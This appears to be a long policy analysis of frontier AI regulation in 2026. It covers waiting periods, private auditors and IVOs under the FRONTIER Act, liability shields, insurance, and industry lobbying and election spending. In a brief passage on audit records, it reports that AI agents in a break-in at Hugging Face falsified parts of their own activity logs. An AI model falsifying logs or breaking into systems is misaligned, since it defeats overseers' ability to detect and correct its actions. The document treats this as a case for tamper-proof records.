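Some critics think the proposals do far too little. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit, called the waiting periods "too fast", according to Common Dreams. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models one at a time, because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. They say companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Lifland's group would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research, which doesn't require judging each model. It wants an early pause followed by an international deal, because it thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

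The strength of this argument depends on how soon AI could replace the researchers who develop it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect this to happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. If they are right, a rule that takes four years to write would come too late, and a 60-day wait would help little. But as recently as August, the most bullish of them gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Because forecasts change this much, it is better to give an agency the power to lengthen the wait quickly than to base a permanent rule on them.

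Others fear that China would overtake a slower United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind, with roughly a sixteenth of the computing power of the leading American laboratories. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up at least half of that lead if China kept its present pace. But China would probably slow down too, because its developers learn a great deal from American models, partly by training on their output, and slower American progress would leave them less to copy. The article estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind.

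The evidence on how much they copy is thin, so the estimate could be wrong by months. Still, it suggests that the United States could safely wait 60 to 90 days on its own, especially with tight chip controls. It could not safely pause for several years without an agreement, as Lifland also accepts.

Distrust of Amodei's motives is harder to settle with numbers. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that he published the November essay 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and that an October filing to investors had already disclosed the training delay. Nobody outside the company can verify the original date, but the article accepts that there was some delay because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)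 reprints a reaction from the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam, who complains that Amodei says nothing about controlling the officials who would have the power to stop AI, and that rules for rich laboratories let them shut out competitors.

These suspicions are a strong reason to discount the voluntary measures, which Anthropic can end at any time. They matter less for a law, which would bind Anthropic and its rivals. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but notes that the only federal bill Anthropic has backed contained none of the strong ones. He suggests that someone write the bill the essay describes and ask Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it.

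## Can private auditors, insurers and courts do part of the work?

Governments struggle to write AI rules quickly and to hire people who can test the models. Several new laws and bills therefore hand some of the work to private organisations and the courts. Auditors would check what developers do, courts would make developers pay for harm, and insurers would charge reckless companies more. All three already discipline other industries, though each has a record of failures.

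### Regulatory markets

The most complete plan for private checking is the regulatory market, described by Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. They argue that legislatures cannot turn goals into technical tests fast enough. But if industry writes the tests, engineers end up settling questions that voters should decide, such as what counts as discrimination. Their plan splits the work:

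1. The government sets the outcome it wants. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as high confidence that a model will not help terrorists make a biological weapon.
2. Private companies and non-profits apply for licences to act as regulators, and each has to show that its methods achieve the outcome.
3. The law requires every AI firm in the field to buy regulation from a licensed provider. A firm can choose its provider and switch.
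4. The private regulator writes requirements, tests the firm's systems and can fine the firm or order changes.
5. The government keeps checking the results. It restricts, suspends or withdraws the licence of a regulator whose clients fall short.

Firms would choose a private regulator based on cost and convenience. Strictness is not supposed to vary, because the licence sets a minimum. A private regulator that invents a cheaper or better test would win customers, a reward that a government department doesn't get.

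A Chinese standard for generative AI, for example, sets numerical targets. Developers need a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Limiting both errors is a good idea, but a model could pass this test and still answer one weapons question in 20, so the right numbers depend on the harm.

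The plan works best where harm is common enough to count. A government can compare the accident rates of two fleets of self-driving cars within months. Suppose instead that a lenient regulator's clients release 20 models a year, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, while a strict regulator's clients release 20 a year, each with a 0.01% chance. The lenient regulator's clients would cause a disaster about once in 50 years, and the strict regulator's clients about once in 500. Both groups would probably have perfect records for decades.

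For biological weapons, Hadfield and Clark would have a group of experts judge each private regulator's methods and revise the criteria as they learn. This is sensible, but it requires the government to employ the kind of experts whose scarcity was a reason for creating the market. They accept this, but expect the job to be smaller because officials would oversee perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. The job would not be smaller for frontier models, because there are only about five companies to oversee.

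Having so few customers also weakens competition, as Hadfield and Clark acknowledge. If five developers shared three private regulators, most regulators would have one or two clients, and losing one would cost them half or all of their income. Washington Mutual's supervisor relied on the bank for a much smaller share of its income and was still too timid to act against it. A regulatory market makes more sense for hiring software or medical chatbots, where hundreds of firms need checking.

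### From the idea to IVOs

Legislators have mostly adopted a milder version of this idea, the independent verification organisation (IVO). In California, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, as he wrote it in 2025, would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify developers who volunteered. Certified developers would have had an extra defence in injury lawsuits. Connecticut has since created a pilot programme in which state-approved IVOs assess AI systems, according to *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026).

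The FRONTIER Act would make IVOs compulsory for the largest developers. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, an organisation applying for a licence must submit its own testing plan, including how it will keep its methods up to date, and show that it is independent of the AI industry. Developers would have a year to comply, starting when the Commerce Department first licenses an IVO with room for a client. The department has 180 days to write the licensing rules, so compulsory assessments might start 18 months or more after the bill became law.

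The IVO gets access to unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, it sends a report to the department and the developer at the same time. The developer has 14 days to say what it will do about any recommended fixes, and the IVO then has a week to say whether that is enough. If the IVO thinks a catastrophe is imminent, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order.

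An IVO would have less power than Hadfield and Clark's private regulators because it could recommend a fix but not order one. The bill would fine a developer up to $1 million a day for refusing access or missing a report, but not for rejecting a recommendation. Later rules might make some fixes compulsory. An IVO would have good reason to point out problems, because it would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had already found the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

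Developers in the bill's middle tier would need only a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. An outside firm would do the audit and would not need a licence. The coming Illinois audits are of the same kind. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* calls the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act a dramatic expansion of the Illinois idea.

The technology trade group NetChoice objected that the June draft's audits could expose trade secrets. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen worried instead that the draft was "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

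### What happens when the audited company pays

The best evidence about private auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the environmental regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan conducted with the regulator.

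The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a new audit system and left 240 under the usual one. Under the new system, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Independent technicians repeated the measurements at a random fifth of the audited sites. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the technicians'.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which is hard to explain by careless measurement. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. The plants then cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest fall that came mostly from the dirtiest plants. Some auditing firms worked under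 both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference came from the incentives rather than from choosing better auditors. Gujarat adopted random assignment as state policy in 2015.

The researchers changed four things together, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from random assignment and how much from the repeat measurements or the pay, or whether copying only one of the four would work. In a related experiment by the same team, the regulator doubled its own inspections of some plants and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance barely improved, because inspectors who used their own judgement were better at finding the worst polluters. It therefore seems best to assign the auditor at random but let the auditor decide where to look.

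A model's safety is harder to measure than a chimney's smoke, but AI audits are easier to repeat in one respect. A chimney's emissions change by the hour, while a developer can keep an exact copy of a model so that a second team can run the same test months later.

Credit-rating agencies have had the same conflict of interest on a larger scale. Before 2008, a bank that had bundled home loans into a security paid an agency such as Moody's to rate it. The bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most generous. Regulators had also written ratings into their own rules, for example on how much capital a bank must hold, so a top rating had value even to a buyer who did not believe it. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that in 2006 Moody's gave its highest rating to 30 mortgage securities every working day, and that 83% of the mortgage securities given that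 rating that year were later downgraded.

Hadfield and Clark themselves cite credit rating agencies as a warning. They blame the agencies' failures on the absence of formal government oversight and a deliberate legal shield against liability for wrong ratings. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board assign an agency to each new security. The final law replaced that plan with a study, and issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate their securities.

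The auditing of American companies is a less discouraging case. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from other work for it, and it missed or tolerated a huge fraud there. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit, made the lead partner rotate off each client every five years, and created a public board to inspect audit firms. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. The system works well enough for investors to rely on it, but it needs the inspectors. In 2023 they found serious gaps in the evidence behind about 46% of the audits they examined, though they deliberately chose riskier ones.

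### What an audit law needs

A company can get a flattering audit in several ways, and an audit law has to prevent all of them. The company can pick a lenient auditor, so someone else should choose. It can reward leniency with a bigger fee, a consulting contract or a job, so the auditor should be paid from a common fund and have no other business with the company. It can hide the worst evidence, so the auditor needs a legal right to see records and speak to staff. It can also have the auditor check something easy, such as whether it followed its own vague plan, so the standard should come from the public.

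The company can also hide a bad report unless the auditor sends it straight to the government. It can accept the report and change nothing unless the law requires a fix. Auditors may also do careless work without any pressure from the company, so someone has to repeat a sample of their work and punish bad auditors.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes several of these safeguards. It warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. This would keep some of the competition that Hadfield and Clark want, because better evaluators would get more work without having to please the companies.

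| An audit law should | FRONTIER Act, yearly compliance audit | FRONTIER Act, IVO | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the choice of auditor away from the company | No | No, though the choice is limited to licensed IVOs | Random assignment suggested |
| Stop pay from rewarding leniency | Fee cannot depend on the result; no financial interest in each other | Conflict and funding rules still to be written | Common fund suggested |
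| Give full access | Yes, with limits on taking notes and copies | Yes, and the IVO must report any limits | Models, unredacted risk reports and answers to questions |
| Use a public standard | Mostly the developer's own framework, above a federal minimum | Yes: expected benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Evaluator gives its own view of the risk |
| Send results past the company | Company publishes a redacted copy | Yes, straight to the Commerce Department | Evaluator publishes its own review |
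| Recheck the auditor | No | Commerce can order a repeat and revoke the licence | Agency ratings suggested |
| Make the company fix problems | It must follow its framework or pay fines | It must reply; fixes not yet compulsory | Fines or a block on new models, among several options |

The July text has strong provisions on access and on rechecking IVOs, but it lets developers choose their own IVOs, which was central to the trouble in Gujarat. The bill would partly address this risk by requiring the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether IVOs are really independent and to recommend changes. But by the time such a report appears, the IVOs will have clients and a reason to oppose any change.

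The state laws cover less of the list. California's AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct, which make bad auditors easier to find but don't change who hires auditors. State approval in Connecticut's pilot can screen out incompetent verifiers. The Illinois audits, like SB 53, hold a developer only to its own promises. They may also never start, because the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is aimed at the Illinois law, among others, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

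Auditors also need reliable records. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026), a column in an accounting trade paper, argues that oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late without records made at the time of the events. The break-in at Hugging Face supports this, since the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. Developers should therefore keep logs that their models cannot edit, which costs little and causes no delay.

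Some people who recommend this market have a stake in it. Clark's employer, Anthropic, would be a customer of any regulatory market for frontier AI. In its June framework, Anthropic asked for tougher safeguards than the FRONTIER Act contains, but the bill it circulated in Congress that autumn was much weaker than the Act (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). The Next Web reported that evaluators would not need a licence under the bill. Accountants would gain work from compulsory audits. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the IVO model, is funded by philanthropists and takes no money from AI companies, so its stake is in its reputation. These stakes don't make their arguments wrong, but they are a reason to pay most attention to advice that goes against the adviser's own interests.

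Private auditors may also serve as a buffer between developers and politicians who want to punish or favour them. Wilf-Townsend considers this increasingly important in the United States.

### What lawsuits can and cannot deter

Courts can also make companies careful without requiring approval before release. Under negligence, a company pays for harm it causes only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Strict liability spares courts from deciding what reasonable care means for a new technology. It also gives companies a reason to avoid some risky releases altogether, because even a careful release can cost them money. Negligence discourages fewer useful products, but people harmed by a careful company get no compensation from it.

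Both rules weaken when the harm is larger than the company can pay for. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". Suppose that extra safety work on a model costs $200 million and cuts the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%. The work prevents $500 million in expected harm, so the company should do it. But if the company can pay at most $100 billion, the work reduces its expected damages under strict liability by only 0.05% of that, or $50 million. The work would make financial sense for the company only if it could pay at least $400 billion.

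A negligence rule works better in this example. A company that does the safety work has taken reasonable care and owes nothing, so the work removes its entire 0.1% risk of having to pay. The work therefore makes financial sense for a company that can pay at least $200 billion. The law professor Steven Shavell worked out this result in the 1980s. The result depends on the court knowing that the safety work was reasonable and being able to tell whether the company did it, which is doubtful for frontier models. Google's parent company might be able to pay $200 billion, but a younger developer probably could not, because the disaster would have ruined the business that makes up most of its value.

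The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts get around this problem by adding punitive damages when a company causes a small harm that could have been an enormous one. If an accident that did $1 million of damage had a one-in-10,000 chance of becoming a trillion-dollar disaster, the extra damages would be about $100 million. The company would then pay for the risk while it still had the money. Recent break-ins by AI agents are the kind of case he had in mind. But judges and juries would have to estimate the chance of something that did not happen, and most US states allow punitive damages only for conduct worse than carelessness. The award in this example would also be 100 times the actual damage, and the Supreme Court has said that awards of more than nine times the actual damage will rarely be constitutional.

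Courts are much better suited to ordinary harms. A company can afford to compensate a family or a hospital, and the prospect of paying again makes it more careful. Lawsuits also uncover facts. The tobacco cases of the 1990s forced companies to release millions of internal documents that no regulator had obtained. A court can similarly order an AI developer to hand over its test records.

The European Union has chosen something close to strict liability for these cases. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply a directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. If the maker refuses to hand over evidence that a court has ordered, the court will presume that the product was defective. The directive covers only harm to individuals, so a company has to rely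 on other law if an AI agent wrecks its systems.

After the veto of S.B. 1047, several U.S. state legislatures put more weight on transparency and less on liability (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Liability regained attention in 2026, when Senate negotiators drafted a bill with a duty of care for AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In October, a House Democrat published a draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

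### Shielding audited companies from lawsuits

SB 813 would have protected developers from some of this liability in exchange for an audit. The policy analyst Dean Ball argued for a similar trade in 2025. A voluntary scheme has to give developers a reason to join, and protection from unpredictable juries in 50 states is a strong one. Uncertain liability can also drive useful products off the market. Several American companies stopped making vaccines in the 1980s as lawsuits multiplied. In 1986 Congress limited the suits and set up a fund, paid for by a small tax on each dose, to compensate people injured by vaccines.

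Unlike SB 813, the vaccine shield came with a fund that injured people could claim from. The FDA, rather than a body the maker had chosen, also decided whether a vaccine was safe enough to sell. A shield makes a lenient auditor more valuable. Suppose a developer expects to pay $300 million a year in ordinary damages, and a certificate would halve that. The certificate is then worth $150 million a year, many times the cost of an audit, so the developer has a strong reason to avoid an auditor who might refuse it. Banks wanted top credit ratings for a similar reason.

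A shield also removes deterrence where lawsuits work best, which is in preventing ordinary injuries. The threat of a lawsuit does little to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt the company anyway, so a shield for such disasters gives up less than it seems to. Anyone who wants to offer a shield would do better to limit it to punitive damages, or to let victims overcome it by proving that the company hid something from the auditor. A law that makes audits compulsory doesn't need to offer one. Anthropic's framework says that complying with federal rules should not bring immunity or even a presumption in the company's favour.

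The FRONTIER Act's July text shields the verifier instead. Nobody could sue a verifier over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless the verifier's wilful misconduct had led to death or serious injury, and the victim would need clear and convincing evidence. A firm that lost $1 billion in a cyberattack could not sue even a verifier that had lied, if nobody was killed or seriously injured. The shield exists because a small non-profit could not pay for a catastrophe, and one lawsuit might frighten every qualified organisation out of the market. But the rating agencies were shielded too, and with little threat of lawsuits, a verifier would mainly fear losing its licence. The bill could let victims sue verifiers that lie while still protecting those that make honest mistakes.

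### Insurance as regulation

Insurers often act like regulators. They inspect buildings, set conditions and charge careless customers more. In 1894, fire insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories, which still tests electrical products. An insurer also avoids the conflict of interest that corrupted the audits in Gujarat, because it pays for any damage that results if an auditor it hired passes a dangerous company.

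Insurance can also make things worse, because a company that is covered for a loss has less reason to prevent it, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines whether insurance reduces harm overall. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has a stake in the answer, though he says the company did not pay for the research.

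He starts by asking what makes companies careless before they buy any insurance. If the threat of lawsuits and lost customers already makes them careful, an insurer can add little, and being insured may make them less careful, a problem known as moral hazard. If something weakens that threat, an insurer could help. He finds several such distortions in frontier AI. Developers may be unable to pay for a catastrophe, they are racing for market share, and their founders tend to be overconfident. One company's safety research also benefits its rivals, and so does its good behaviour, because a terrible accident at one company would damage the reputation of them all. Each company therefore has too little incentive to be careful.

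Insurers that compete for customers sometimes underprice risks to win business, or settle for superficial checks. Trout therefore recommends a law that requires the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, which ordinary policies usually exclude. The law would also encourage them to form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. He would not let a company meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns, since it would then be insuring itself. He thinks requiring every AI firm to carry a little cover for routine accidents would do less good, because the market already gives firms fairly good reasons to prevent them.

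American nuclear power has a similar arrangement. Each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every American reactor operator owes a share, up to a total of about $16 billion. Federal law limits liability beyond that total. After Three Mile Island, the operators set up their own institute to inspect and grade one another's plants, and the industry's mutual insurer takes the institute's work into account. *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1994 book, describes the institute. The arrangement has worked alongside a powerful federal regulator, so it doesn't show that insurance can replace one.

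If AI developers formed a mutual insurer, they would own the body that inspects them and could use its entry conditions to keep out new competitors. The mutual would also have no past AI catastrophes on which to base its prices. Commercial insurers are wary for the same reason, and in late 2025 several large American ones asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study insurance and cybersecurity, drew discouraging lessons for AI from cyber insurance, where insurers have also had to price a threat that keeps changing.

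The hardest limit to get round is the size of a disaster, because an insurer cares about losses only up to the amount it has promised to pay. If a developer had $10 billion of cover, the $200 million of safety work described earlier would halve the chance of disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%, but it would cut the insurer's expected payout by only $5 million. The insurer would therefore have no financial reason to insist on the work. It would insist on inexpensive precautions, such as closing a test network to the internet or checking the traffic that leaves it. Checking that traffic might have exposed the break-in at Hugging Face sooner.

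## How do AI companies weaken rules and regulators?

AI companies help shape the rules under which auditors and insurers would check them. They lobby legislators, pay for research and spend money on elections. All of this is legal, and some of it improves the rules, because developers know things about their models that officials don't. It is hard to show when a company's influence has made a rule worse for the public.

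### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of regulatory capture in 1971. He argued that industries often seek regulation because the state can do things that they cannot, such as keeping out competitors. If a rule is worth $100 million to five companies, each has a good reason to lobby for it, while 100 million customers lose a dollar each and hardly notice. He pointed out, for example, that American states in the 1930s tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and to set stricter weight limits where trucks competed most directly with railways.

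Companies can also gain from weak rules, which Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who studied the FDA, calls corrosive capture. He and David Moss of Harvard Business School wanted stronger proof from people who allege either kind of capture. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes their definition, in which regulation moves repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's through "the intent and action of the industry itself". An accuser therefore has to show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it, and that the industry deliberately caused the move. Carpenter and Moss found that most accusers never prove that the industry caused it.

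The public interest is the hardest part to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests inferring it from the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. This works for an agency that neglects the law it administers, as the Office of Thrift Supervision did with Washington Mutual, but it works badly for frontier models, because the United States has no federal statute on them and the dispute is about what one should contain.

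A weak rule can also have other causes, and each would leave different evidence:

| Possible cause of a weak rule | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Capture | Officials move towards the industry's position after it puts pressure on them, and similar officials who felt no pressure do not |
| Ordinary lobbying | The industry argues its case, opponents get a similar hearing, and officials can defend the decision on its merits |
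| Too few staff | The agency is also slow at work that the industry wants done, such as answering applications |
| Sincere belief in light rules | Officials held the view before the industry approached them, and apply it to other industries too |

### The channels, according to people who watch them

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts were mostly American and included congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

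Experts in 15 interviews said AI companies weaken regulation through agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials discuss and in what terms. Companies regularly tell policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China. They also publish their own safety plans, which then become the starting point for laws. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight over technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, where the outsider usually loses because the military produces the numbers.

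Direct advocacy came up in 13 of the interviews conducted by Wei and colleagues. Industry hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, when the total number of AI lobbyists was more than twice that of the year before. In Brussels, 77% of the meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials registered that year were with industry. These figures measure access, and officials may have ignored much of what they heard. Wei and colleagues also write that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. In 2023, for example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a licensing agency to the US Senate. A month later, Time magazine reported that the company had lobbied the EU to keep general-purpose models out of the AI Act's high-risk category.

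The funding of academics came up in ten interviews. Companies pay for laboratories and professorships, and they control the computing power needed for research on large models. A company can shift a debate without changing anyone's mind by supporting researchers who already agree with it. One AI ethics researcher recalled asking a small group of critics of corporate influence at an AI ethics conference how many had ever had ties to Google's DeepMind, and a large share had. This suggests that such ties are common, though these people had remained critics.

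Experts raised companies' control of information in nine interviews. They mentioned that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and that companies show officials selected success stories. Later cases are clearer. For example, OpenAI put an 18-day limit on the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic made redactions to METR's assessment. Even when a company has a legitimate reason to withhold evidence, the public has to rely on the company's judgement.

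Experts in seven interviews worried about the influence of status, a form of shared culture. Some elected officials want to be close to "the cool tech CEO", and some executives who oppose regulation describe outside experts as out of date and say that only engineers who build AI understand it. Experts in another seven interviews brought up companies' influence over the media, though two experts pointed out that some news outlets strongly oppose the technology industry.

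The experts disagreed about the movement of staff between companies and government. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, joined the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act that would have covered the company. But the French government had its own reason to protect a national champion. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules on general-purpose models, but the final Act included them. In the United States, the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, joined Microsoft, which became the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI forums. Dean Ball, who wrote the proposal to regulate developers by their spending, advised the Trump White House on AI and was about to join OpenAI in June 2026.

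Other industries offer better evidence about people moving between government and industry, because researchers there found ways to tell whether companies had influenced officials or the officials already agreed with them. One group of economists found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost about 24% of their revenue on average when that senator left office. The lobbyists knew as much about policy as before, so clients had been paying for the connection. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to law firms that later hired them. Nobody can run a similar test on AI yet, because no agency has made enough decisions about AI companies.

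Most of the experts did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, but many were uneasy about how much influence the industry had. The counts of experts naming each channel are better evidence of what experts notice than of which channels work, because the sample was small and not random, and people who have just read a list of channels are likely to pick from it. The experts also disagreed about the purpose of regulation. They named 14 goals, and only preventing harm came up in nearly every interview (15 of 17). Because they disagree about what the public interest is, they will also disagree about whether a given rule has departed from it.

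### Counting capture in the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 "mechanisms" of capture in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicting roles, market power, evasion of the law, and influence on public debate. Seven researchers drew up the list by meeting weekly for ten months to discuss news about AI regulation and by reading the literature on tobacco, oil and drug companies. They then looked for the mechanisms in 100 news articles, 25 drawn at random from their own collection and 75 taken from Reuters coverage of the EU's negotiations over the AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

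The researchers found 249 instances of capture, most often influence on public debate and evasion of the law. They judged that 49 of the articles contained a justification for capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or that it is red tape (15). Ten articles described people moving between government and industry or holding conflicting roles. Six of these articles were about cases in the United States, three in Britain and one in France.

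The totals depend heavily on choices the team made. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from its own collection but in 3% of those from Reuters. Two people labelled each article separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100. They had no label in common for 35 articles until they discussed their disagreements. The researchers acknowledge these limits and say their results do not establish a causal effect on regulation.

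The study's labels are also much broader than Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. Hyping a product and breaking copyright law both count as mechanisms of capture, whether or not any rule changed. Treating "regulation stifles innovation" as a justification for capture is a particular problem because the claim is sometimes true, as the fall in app launches after the GDPR suggests, and a person who makes it may not be a lobbyist. The study is most useful as a list of places to look for capture.

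Industry influence may have contributed to the EU's delay to its rules on high-risk AI. The Commission's explanation was partly that the technical standards were not ready, which sounds like a shortage of time and staff. Birhane and colleagues say that the Commission adopted the industry's call to "simplify" the Act without questioning it. Companies also have many seats on the bodies that write the standards, and one of Wei's experts suspected that some of them might be slowing the work on purpose. All three accounts could be true. Checking them would require the committees' records, to see who asked for each extension and whether work that the companies wanted finished was also late.

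### The 2026 elections as a test of money

Only four of Wei's experts considered political donations an important channel in early 2024. But in August 2025, a network called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million from technology investors and executives. It consists mainly of super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The network wants light federal rules that would override state laws. Within months, a rival network, Public First, formed to support candidates who want stricter rules.

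NDTV Profit reported the results two days after the November vote, when two races were still undecided:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic |
| Spending on the elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |
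| Candidates it backed who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Outsiders can check only part of the spending. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that found $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 races, well below the two networks' combined total. Each network includes a non-profit that does not have to name its donors. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic gave its millions to Public First's non-profit on condition that the money would not go to elections. That condition has limited effect, because the non-profit can then spend more of its other money on elections. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised the secrecy on Public First's side, although Transformer covers the AI safety movement closely.

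The largest contest was in Manhattan. Bores, a state legislator, had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, and Leading the Future made him its first target. It lost little by attacking him, since he was not close to the frontrunner when Weigel (2025) wrote *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. Public First and its allies then spent about $19 million supporting him, more than twice what his opponents spent attacking him. In June he narrowly lost the Democratic primary to another state legislator, Micah Lasher.

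If the attack on Bores was meant to keep a supporter of AI regulation out of Congress, it failed. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue the same agenda. He also supports a moratorium on new data centres, which Bores did not. The result does not show how the attack affected Bores's vote. In *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (Axios, 2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for regulation, said that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attack and that the backlash had lifted him. But advertisements supporting Bores could also have lifted him, and Lasher had $10 million of help from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg.

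Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, thinks the main audience was other politicians. By attacking one legislator, a network hopes to deter the rest from regulating AI. This effect could be large but invisible, because nobody can count the bills that legislators were too frightened to write. The available evidence suggests it was smaller than the industry had hoped. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* quotes an insider who thought the network was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after protests from OpenAI's employees, and in October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

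The 41 general-election wins by candidates Leading the Future backed are weak evidence of its influence. About nine in ten House members who run again usually win, and the network mostly chose safe seats. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most Leading the Future spent on one of these races was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline", in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

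Public First claimed a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. Winning candidates it backed included Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, and Manny Rutinel, an author of Colorado's AI law. But 2026 was a very good year for Democrats, who also won in Texas, where AI networks were not the main spenders. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes anger about data centres, but also national conditions that strongly favoured Democrats. Many of the same candidates would have won seats in Congress in such a year without any help from Anthropic.

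Politicians do not always back the policies favoured by the groups that helped them win. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, another of its main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails on AI.

Earlier research on campaign donations suggests that AI companies' donations may do more to get them meetings with policymakers than to change votes. Stephen Ansolabehere and two colleagues reviewed about 40 studies in 2003 and found that donations usually had no measurable effect on how legislators voted. In an experiment that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016, an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings and told some of them, chosen at random, that the attendees were donors. Those offices were three to four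 times as likely to offer a meeting with a senior policymaker. Because the offices were chosen at random, existing agreement with the group cannot explain the difference.
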